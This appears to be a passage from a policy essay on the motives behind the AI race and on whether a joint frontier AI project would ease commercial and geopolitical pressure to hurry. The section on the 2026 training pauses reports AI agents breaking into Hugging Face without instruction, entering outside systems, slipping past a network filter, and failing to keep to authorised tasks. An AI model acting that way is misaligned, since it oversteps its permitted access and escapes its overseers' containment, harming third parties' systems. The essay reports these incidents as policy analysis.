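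Amodei says competition for staff can encourage caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, so it is not strong evidence. But if he is right, a merger would remove this pressure too, because staff who disliked the joint project's safety practices would have no rival frontier developer to join.

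Employees have less reason than executives to make the industry look good. By the end of July, OpenAI researchers were among the signers of the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required coordination to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone stopped. The signers are more believable because they publicly criticised the pace of an industry that pays them. But they are not a random sample of staff, and we cannot tell from the belief that no company can slow down alone whether directors fear for their revenue, their country or their reputation.

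The emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are the closest thing to private testimony about motives. In 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Two years later Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman, objected to giving Musk control because OpenAI was supposed to prevent a dictatorship built on AGI. The founders feared a rival company and later one another, while China plays little part in these exchanges. The emails are about a decade old, and the parties to the lawsuit chose which ones to disclose, so they are better evidence of why OpenAI was founded than of why it competes now.

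### Why an appeal to China can serve the speaker

In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the essay as an example of an American narrative that the two powers are already racing, and traces much of the lobbying behind that narrative to the technology industry.

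Few legislators are persuaded when a company objects that a proposed safety rule would cost it money, so the company can instead present its interest as the nation's by saying that the rule would let China win. Legislators cannot easily check this claim, because the companies know far more about how close any rival is. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. They cite an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues on technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. They also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion elsewhere that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues allow that some people who tell this story probably believe it.

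A company can sincerely believe an argument that benefits it, so the benefit alone does not show that the company is lying. A better test is whether the company keeps making the argument after it stops resisting regulation. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI development, so he no longer needed China as a reason to avoid regulation. He still insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which suggests that he believes it.

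The test is imperfect, however, because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. In September he had argued that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. A slowdown that preserves the current order is attractive to whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), a critic, makes a similar point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. He blames the danger on a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money.

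### Money and the nearest rival

Companies that endorsed a slowdown kept raising money to go faster. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work and that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of the document required for a stock-market listing.

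A sincere participant in a prisoner's dilemma would also do this, though it can look like hypocrisy. A company that wanted everyone to slow down, but feared being the only one to do so, would argue for a common limit and carry on until one existed. The fundraising therefore does not show that the endorsements were false, but it does show that agreeing with Amodei in public did not stop these companies from raising capital, as we would expect if they had a strong commercial motive.

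It also matters which competitor is closest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on its distance from the runner-up, and teams further back make no difference. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a Western slowdown to threaten the lead. If so, a director at either company who cuts a month of testing is probably responding to the other. Fear of China might still explain why the company exists or why the government lets it move quickly, but it would be a poor explanation for a launch date.

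### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while the company was testing their cybersecurity skills. Nobody had told them to attack it. Axios reported at the end of that month that Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had entered outside systems during tests, and said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

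The next pause was broader. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

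If companies really could not risk losing a week, they would not have done this. One could conclude that competitive pressure is weaker than executives claim, and that "we cannot slow down alone" is partly an excuse.

The pauses were short, which is a reason not to read that much into them. In Gan's main case, a lab that delays its arrival by a month on its own loses about 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff. A two-week delay would lose it about 1.4 per cent, and less if only part of the training stopped. A company would accept that loss to avoid a second public break-in, even under the intense rivalry that Gan assumes. The company that pauses also keeps more of the benefit than in Gan's model, because lawsuits, investigations and lost customers after a break-in fall mainly on the company whose agents did it.

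OpenAI and Anthropic also paused at roughly the same time, which put each at less of a competitive disadvantage. Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts that two rivals can pace each other when both see the danger as high, and the pauses in late summer 2026 look a little like that. Training runs are private, so outsiders could not see whether other companies used those weeks to catch up.

Incidents seem to have briefly outweighed competition. Each pause in training followed an incident, and the August pauses ended within weeks. The shelved release is the strongest evidence that competitive pressure is weak, because a missed launch directly loses a company customers and the reported reason was a failed internal test. A company that stopped for months without an incident, while a close rival continued, would be much better evidence.

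### An accord with no limit on speed

On 29 September, about two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

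The companies committed to four layers of control. They would monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor would check it again, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of the text, including a sentence that makes each company responsible for developing "its own technology safely". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law.

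These commitments do not limit speed. A company can comply while training the largest model it can afford and releasing it as soon as its own controls allow. The accord has no minimum testing period, no ceiling on computing power and no rule on when to stop. An auditor's findings might delay a release, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. A company in a hurry could look for a quick auditor.

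Leaders at four of the signatory companies had just endorsed pacing. The accord's lack of a speed limit might mean that their endorsements meant little, or equally that the White House would not accept a limit. Trump had already rejected a slowdown. Amodei had written in September that some forms of coordination on speed face legal obstacles and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In November he said that the accord had advocated steps similar to his first proposal, on outside evaluators, and then asked for speed limits in law, so he evidently did not think the accord had settled the matter.

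### Is China racing to AGI?

Racing to AGI is narrower than competing in AI. A government can subsidise chips, promote AI in factories and want national champions without trying to reach AGI before anyone else.

Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not, at least in public, talk or act as if they had that goal. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek also publish the weights of many of their models, which would be strange if China saw AI as a decisive weapon.

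Each of these observations has another explanation. A state that was racing would have reason to say nothing about it. Publishing weights suits a country that is behind, since it wins users abroad and reduces what the leader can charge. American export controls limit the advanced chips that China can buy, and a shortage of chips could make its government look less interested in AGI than it is. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

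The case that China is racing relies heavily on inference from its ambitions and from how valuable winning would be. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. That is strong evidence of what influential Americans feared or wanted, but weak evidence of what Beijing was doing. Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is also weak evidence of Beijing's actions.

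The Chinese response to Amodei's first essay does not settle whether China is racing, either. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. A government racing from behind would refuse a slowdown that preserved its rivals' lead, but one that was not racing would still resent a plan in which democracies coordinate first, keep their chip controls and invite China last.

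On balance, the evidence favours Rendall and colleagues' view, with moderate confidence. This assessment would change if Beijing pooled its best laboratories under one programme, stopped them from publishing, or moved scarce chips from commercial services into a single training run. Some of this would be hard to hide, since large data centres are visible and foreign engineers use Chinese models every day.

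The United States could race against China even if China were not racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to join if the story of a race takes hold in Washington. This is a problem for a joint frontier project that leaves China out, because MacAskill's design, with its enlarged training runs and American majority, might look to Beijing like the Manhattan-style programme that the commission recommended.

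### How Washington behaves

Fear of China dominates what American officials say about AI. The administration's 2025 action plan is titled *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the winner takes everything. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all just supported pacing, so his refusal suggests that officials do not talk about a race only because companies lobby them to. However, firms that had not joined the call may have kept lobbying.

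One argument for racing is that a lead can improve safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead because it could later "cash in" part of its lead to spend more time on making AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed both that China would not attack first and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. Trump's answer to the leading laboratories supports the second objection, because they asked to use some of their lead and he wanted to keep all of it.

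Officials have acted on this fear. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The article also mentions reports that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Stan quotes Kratsios as rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". The US government regards AI as an instrument of power and does not want other states to have a say in it.

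Other decisions fit badly with a race for survival. Washington has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that the government has not raced consistently. A state convinced that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips. Supporters can answer that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but they also earn Nvidia a great deal of money. In early 2025 the administration's cost-cutting drive targeted recently hired federal staff, who, according to Rendall and colleagues, included most of those working on AI. Two years after the commission's report, private companies still build America's frontier models.

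Officials' fear of China looks real but not overriding. They act on it when that means restricting foreigners or refusing treaties, which costs the government little, but less reliably when it means giving up export revenue.

Prestige is harder to trace. People seldom admit to seeking it, so its absence from essays and strategies proves little, and most acts that would win prestige also promise money or security. Renaming AI is an exception, since the new name brings no revenue or military advantage. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law permits. The White House had already announced Xi's agreement to the term as a result of their summit. Altman answered Trump's refusal by suggesting that a slowdown could win him the Nobel Peace Prize, evidently thinking that glory might persuade him. Both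 episodes show a taste for recognition, but neither shows that the desire for recognition makes anyone build AI faster.

### Ranking the motives

The ranking below is a judgement about which motives most push each party to hurry. The confidence ratings apply to each motive's rank, since all of these motives probably exist to some degree.

| Rank | Companies | Confidence | US government | Confidence |
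|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commercial rivalry with the nearest competitors | High | Fear that China will lead | Fairly high |
| 2 | Fear that the wrong company or state will build powerful AI first | Medium | Economic gain | Medium |
| 3 | Belief that delay withholds great benefits | Low | Military advantage in its own right | Low |
| 4 | Prestige and personal ambition | Low | Prestige | Low |

Commercial rivalry ranks first among companies' motives because a chief executive's admission, critics' accounts and the companies' own fundraising all support it. There is real evidence that people fear AI being built by the wrong developer, but it is hard to weigh because those who express this fear also profit from it. Ambition and belief in AI's benefits may well rank higher for researchers than for the companies that employ them.

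Economic gain ranks second for the US government mainly because of the chip sales. Military advantage ranks below it only because the fear of China already includes most of the military argument. The order should change if Washington would want AI weapons just as urgently with no rival in AI, but public evidence can hardly show whether it would.

The evidence on the Chinese government's motives supports little more than a guess. Economic growth and independence from American technology probably matter more to it than reaching AGI before the United States. This ranking is important for a joint project, because a government that mainly fears exclusion might accept guaranteed access and a share of the profits, while one determined to get there first would not.

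## Would a single developer still be under commercial pressure to hurry?

Merging all the developers would end the commercial rivalry that ranks first among the companies' motives, but it would not by itself end the need to earn a return on the money already spent. That would depend on who pays for the joint project and what they expect back.

### Does the leader take the whole market?

The fear of rivals is strongest where people expect a winner-take-all market. Training a frontier model costs so much that the seller with the most customers to spread the cost over may be able to undercut everyone else. Some people also argue that a small lead will widen by itself once AI systems do most AI research. Anthropic made a version of this argument to investors before it listed its shares in November 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the core of the company's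 business plan is "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

So far no company has kept the lead for long. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro topped several public rankings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within a week, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Revenue has shifted too. Anthropic took in $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but in the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion. The Wall Street Journal partly credited Anthropic's coding tool, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

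The most direct evidence of customers switching comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on OpenAI, takes its figures from a Wall Street Journal chart. OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic's, rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they probably switch more than most businesses do. Even as its share fell, OpenAI's total revenue stayed near $50 billion a year from the end of September to the end of November.

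Larger buyers seem to be more loyal. In a mid-2025 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, 11 per cent of business buyers had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it in total, but many of them may also be buying more from OpenAI.

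A company that had won the market would have little reason to cut prices, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both cut prices on some models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told investors further cuts were possible. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, also limit prices. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which came close to o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at about three months. A leader can therefore charge a high price for a new capability only briefly, and then needs another one.

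This evidence suggests that the present market is not winner-take-all, but it does not suggest that competition is mild. If some customers can move a large part of their spending within weeks of a launch, the launch date matters a great deal, perhaps more than if they had already settled on one supplier. The evidence is also a weak guide to a future in which AI systems improve themselves. Investors who cover OpenAI's losses must expect large profits later, though these could come from a growing market with several sellers as well as from a monopoly.

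Merging every serious developer would remove the fear of losing customers, just as it removes Gan's contest term. If a Chinese company outside the project kept publishing open models a few months behind the project's, customers could still leave, so the fear would weaken but not disappear.

### Would a monopolist want a better product?

A single seller may even be slower than an ordinary company with no particular reason to hurry, because each new model replaces one it already sells. Economists call this the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose a sole developer makes $100 billion a year in profit from its current model and would make $160 billion from a better one. The better model would add only $60 billion a year to its profit. A newcomer that took over the whole market with the same model would gain the full $160 billion, so it has much more reason to build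 the model quickly.

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out that this comparison leaves out what the monopolist loses if the newcomer succeeds. Suppose that if the newcomer enters, the two companies compete on price, and the newcomer earns $90 billion and the old monopolist $40 billion. The monopolist then earns $160 billion if it gets the better model first and $40 billion if the newcomer does, so being first is worth $120 billion to it. That is twice what the better model was worth without a threat, and more than the newcomer's $90 billion. The monopolist therefore hurries to pre-empt entry. The result generally holds when competition lowers the industry's total profit, as it usually does.

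Gilbert and Newbery assumed that whoever spends more gets the invention. Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that their result can reverse when nobody knows when research will succeed. A monopolist then has less reason than a challenger to hasten an invention that would make its own profitable product worthless, so it spends less if the invention is big enough to take the whole market. AI research looks more like Reinganum's case, since spending more doesn't guarantee a breakthrough.

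The best evidence comes from another industry, hard-disk drives. Mitsuru Igami studied its move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. He found that established companies had lower costs than newcomers and strong reasons to pre-empt them, but still adopted the new drives later. Igami attributed at least 57 per cent of this delay to their reluctance to compete with their own products, known as the replacement effect. This suggests that the replacement effect can outweigh the incentive to pre-empt rivals even in a market with open entry.

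A ban on outside training would, if it worked, strengthen the replacement effect by removing the threat of newcomers. In the example, the better model would again be worth $60 billion to the sole developer instead of $120 billion. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less computing. If the amount needed fell by two thirds every year, after three years a legal run just below the limit could match a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start of the period. The organisation would have to keep lowering the limit or worry about newcomers again. States that refused to sign could enter at any time, though they would lose AI-related trade.

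The single-company variant that Bostrom describes has other protections against newcomers, such as limits on their access to advanced chips and a waiver of competition law that would let the company buy them. The company would probably slow down if it could buy a threatening newcomer instead of having to outrun it. However, founders may start new laboratories in order to sell them to the company.

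The replacement effect also depends on how profitable the old model is compared with the new one. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $118 billion a year at their latest rates. If a merged company could turn all of that into profit, and AGI would bring a profit of $1 trillion a year, the replacement effect would reduce the value of AGI to the company by only about 12 per cent. The effect could slow ordinary upgrades considerably, but it would be weakest when the company was close to AGI, which is when proponents of a joint project most want the developer to go slowly.

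### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe

The need for income is easier to see in company accounts, though Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic's come from its filings with the American securities regulator before its listing, although its third-quarter results are unaudited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Most of OpenAI's come from unnamed people who described its internal accounts or investor presentations, and newspapers have not been able to confirm these figures.

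| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion (unconfirmed) | $17 billion (unaudited) |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion, or $13.5 billion with staff pay in shares (unconfirmed) | $0.6 billion (unaudited) |
| Cash flow | Burn of $45 billion expected in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (unconfirmed) | Inflow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 |
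| Money in hand | More than $130 billion (company statement) | $132 billion at the end of September, before the listing |
| Future computing costs | About $750 billion by 2030 (unconfirmed) | $901 billion in commitments, some running to 2036 |

OpenAI's financial figures have changed a lot within a few months. In late September, reports put its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) at $70 billion. The real figure was about $50 billion, and the company blamed the gap on how its partners' sales were counted. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, later gave a similar figure for the end of September. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the figure had not grown by the end of November and was almost 20 per cent below the internal target. Dina (2026) writes in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that the expected cash burn for 2026 is about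 80 per cent above OpenAI's earlier forecast, but could not verify this independently. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's obligations are much larger than its sales. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. That $70.7 billion is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic also plans to spend $125–150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chip maker AMD, which the total excludes because those deals have no fixed dollar amounts. However, part of the larger estimates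 depends on how much capacity suppliers deliver, so Anthropic may end up paying less.

Obligations like these push a company to hurry when it might run out of money or has to persuade new investors before the next bill arrives. If Anthropic owes Google the same amount whether it releases its next model in March or June, the debt does not change what it loses by waiting, which is three months of extra sales. An owner with plenty of cash would therefore ignore the debt when choosing a release date.

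Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is about to run out of money. Anthropic raised about $105 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale, excluding what its founders earned from selling their own shares. With the $132 billion it already had, it could pay its bills at next year's rate for more than three years. OpenAI's $130 billion would cover about three years of its expected losses. But OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, and it is still seeking $20 billion from investors, after first seeking at least $30 billion at a higher valuation. The Journal's sources linked the stalled sales to the cool reception of GPT-6.2. This gives OpenAI a strong reason to release something better soon.

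A pause in training also costs less when customers want more computing than a company can supply, because the machines that stop training can serve those customers if the contracts and hardware allow it. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter because demand exceeded what it had booked. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. The delay is further evidence that its debts do not determine every decision, though Anthropic also told investors it would not slow down on its own.

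Outside shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic's pace. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. But shareholders can sell, and the seven founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price. Suppliers also have an interest in speed. Amazon and Google, which together own 28.4 per cent of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

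A merger would not cancel these contracts. Together the two companies face about $1.65 trillion in future computing costs, if the report about OpenAI is right. Governments that merged them would have to take over the contracts, pay the suppliers to end them, or leave the companies responsible for them. In MacAskill's design, a company that was not one of the project's contractors would still owe its suppliers, but it could not train the models it had expected to earn the money from, because outside training would be banned. The company would press the project to release strong models early so that it could sell services based on them.

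### The price of a year's delay

Suppose a joint project raises $1 trillion, which Forethought expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade, and its investors want 5 per cent a year. If the project has no income for a year, it owes them $50 billion in returns. After five such years it owes about $276 billion, because unpaid returns also earn 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, which private investors in a risky company might want, it would owe $100 billion after one year and about $611 billion after five.

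A project financed by members' dues has no lenders who could call in a loan, and its director can postpone a release without explaining the delay to investors. The cost falls on the member governments, which could have used the $1 trillion to repay their own debts. Their finance ministries would weigh the dues against hospitals and armies in each annual budget. This pressure is slower and more diffuse than pressure from lenders and investors, and it could even delay the project if ministers cut the dues.

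The $50 billion would only keep investors no worse off. Owners who also want the profit lose much more from a delay. If the finished AI would earn $500 billion a year indefinitely, those earnings, discounted at 5 per cent, are worth $10 trillion on the day it launches. Launching a year later reduces the value today by about $480 billion. Members of MacAskill's project would be owners in this sense, because they would receive returns on their equity.

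Profit-seeking owners would still accept some delays. They would lose everything in a catastrophe, so owners who require a 5 per cent annual return should agree to wait a year if that raised the chance of avoiding one from 80 per cent to above 84 per cent. Owners who require 10 per cent would need it to rise above 88 per cent. In Gan's terms, a 5 per cent annual return is a hurdle of about 0.4 per cent a month, which is higher than the 0.25 per cent in his common rule but far below the 8.3 per cent that three racing labs face. The need for a return is a much weaker reason to hurry than rivalry, at least in his model and at these rates.

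Bostrom thinks his officially favoured company might be able to raise money cheaply, which would reduce the cost of waiting. He also thinks shareholders' non-financial interests would influence it more than they influence a typical company, because its products could change the shareholders' own lives. For example, a pension fund whose members could be harmed by a disaster has a reason to be patient that isn't reflected in the share price.

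MacAskill's plan to sell equity in stages would give the project a reason to hurry. Each sale would finance the next training run, so the project would periodically have to convince buyers that the last run had been worth the money. OpenAI's trouble raising its latest round shows how quickly a disappointing model can lower the price. A project that raised all its money at the start would avoid this pressure, if governments were willing to commit $1 trillion before seeing any results.

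### Intelsat, Airbus and CERN

Earlier joint bodies have used all of these forms of financing. Intelsat, which MacAskill takes as his model, was partly owned by the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which had ordinary shareholders. The US Congress created Comsat as a private company in 1962, and in 1964 Comsat sold $200 million of shares, half to the public and half to telephone companies. It then became Intelsat's manager and American member, initially with 61 per cent of the investment. Other countries' members were mostly state telephone administrations. Members paid in capital, Intelsat charged for its circuits, and members received a return, with a target of 14 per cent a year for much of Intelsat's history.

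Comsat moved fast. Countries signed the first agreements in August 1964, and Comsat launched its first commercial satellite, Early Bird, the following April. Intelsat covered the whole world by July 1969. Shareholders' wish for a return may have helped, but the United States also wanted a working system before the Soviet Union had one, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the speed came from commercial pressure.

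Some owners had a reason to go slowly. AT&T, Comsat's largest shareholder, also owned telephone cables under the Atlantic, as did several European telephone administrations. Satellites took calls away from those cables. This was Arrow's replacement effect inside a joint organisation, and American regulators had to divide new traffic between satellites and cables. A joint AI project whose members also owned large software companies might face a similar conflict.

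Intelsat also shows how opening a protected market can bring back the pressure to hurry. Its members had to consult it before setting up a separate international system that might harm it economically. In 1984 the US government decided to allow private competitors anyway, and the first, PanAmSat, launched a satellite in 1988. Intelsat's managers came to think that a treaty organisation was too slow to compete, so it became a private company in 2001.

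Airbus had patient owners for its first thirty years. French and German companies founded the consortium in 1970, and Spanish and British companies joined later. Governments lent much of the money for each new aircraft and recovered it through a levy on sales, so Airbus did not have to repay them on schedule if a plane sold badly. The governments kept paying even when Airbus sold almost none of its first model, the A300, between late 1975 and 1977. Later its parent company, EADS, listed on the stock market. In June 2006 EADS shares fell by about a quarter in a day after it announced new delays to the A380, and the heads of both Airbus and EADS lost their jobs within weeks. The wiring problems behind the delays would have arisen under either form of ownership, but after the listing investors reacted to a delay the same day.

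Airbus was still in a race with Boeing for customers. Its state loans let it tolerate losses and stay in the competition longer. A government that finances one of several developers may therefore prolong a race that a private investor would have abandoned.

CERN comes closest to a project without commercial pressure. Its member states pay dues roughly in proportion to national income, and it has nothing to sell. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented, into the public domain. When a fault damaged its new collider in September 2008, CERN kept it shut for 14 months, then ran it at half its design energy for two years while engineers made sure the repairs were safe. A company with creditors would have found it much harder to proceed that slowly.

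Relying on members' dues also limited how fast CERN could build. In 2001 it found that the Large Hadron Collider would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned. The members did not cover the gap, so CERN cut other work, borrowed from the European Investment Bank and finished later. A developer funded this way would be slow, as intended, but it might be too slow to stay ahead of outsiders.

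CERN is an imperfect comparison because nobody buys particle collisions, so its members were never tempted to sell them. A joint AI project's models might earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a finance minister would probably propose selling access to them to replace the country's dues. Unless its treaty forbade this, I would expect a dues-funded project to drift towards charging for its models, which would bring back the need for income.

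### Competition among the companies that use the shared model

Even a project with no rivals and no debts would supply its models to others. Intelsat sold circuits wholesale to telephone companies, which sold calls to the public. A joint AI project could likewise sell its models wholesale to companies that adapt them for hospitals, banks and programmers. Those companies would compete for customers much as they do now.

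One proposal would divide the work this way deliberately. A single Western project would do all the pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Its only other work would be testing for catastrophic risks and training its own AI research agents. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models, build products, sell access and check that particular uses were safe. Only the central project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western developers could not race each other at that stage. Since the project could sell nothing to the public, it could not charge monopoly prices or spend monopoly profits on lobbying. As the proposal's supporters accept, it is uncertain whether anyone could enforce these limits on an organisation with the world's best AI. The race with other countries would also remain.

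The limit on pre-training may be in the wrong place, because companies now get much of their progress from later stages, especially reinforcement learning. xAI said when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. The training that OpenAI paused in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, was also reinforcement learning. If five companies could each apply as much reinforcement learning as they liked to the same starting model, they would race at the stage where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began. To prevent this, the central project would have to limit reinforcement learning as well, which would leave the companies with little more than product design.

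Competition over products would still tempt companies to skip tests or give an AI agent access to a customer's systems too early. The resulting accidents would probably be smaller than a failure in the underlying model, because the central project would have tested that model before handing it over. However, a company that received a new model a month before the others would gain customers, so each company would also lobby for early access and offer favours in return.

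Releasing every model to all the companies on the same day would prevent any of them from gaining on the others by getting the project to hurry. They might still lobby together for an earlier release, because a stronger model would bring all of them more business. Companies with large computing contracts to pay off would lobby hardest. The project would have more reason to listen if it relied on their licence fees, because it would lose income when they lost sales.

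## Would member states stop fearing each other's gains?

A merger that left China out would not end Washington's fear that China will lead. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson explain in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) why that fear might even grow. Beijing could respond to a single Western project by merging its own laboratories, and the American lead would then stay the same or shrink. China could also try harder to steal the project's weights, or slow the project by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And an American government that had justified the merger to voters as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause later.

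The counter-argument is that pooled computing power would lengthen the lead and leave more time for safety. Hadshar and Davidson accept this, but think bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel out the gain. Their best guess is that the race with China would probably intensify. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete, which is plausible while American export controls last. Even then, Washington would have to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety, which Trump has not been.

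### What a partner's larger gain costs

Even if every important state joined, members might still fear each other, because the project could strengthen some more than others. Grieco (1988) gives the classic account of this fear in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. No world government protects states, so each worries that a partner will one day use a larger gain against it. Grieco argues that all states fear falling behind, without assuming that they all want to come out on top.

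He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times the gap between its partner's gain and its own, where k is how sensitive the state is to that gap. Grieco thinks k is lower between countries that do not expect to fight each other, but always above zero. Suppose a joint project offers a state 10 and its partner 14. If k is 0.5, the state values the deal at 10 − 0.5 × 4, or 8. It refuses if staying out is worth 9, even though joining would give it 10.

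| State's gain | Partner's gain | k | Value of the deal | Value of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Join |
| 10 | 14 | 0.5 | 8 | 9 | Refuse |
| 10 | 14 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 | Join |
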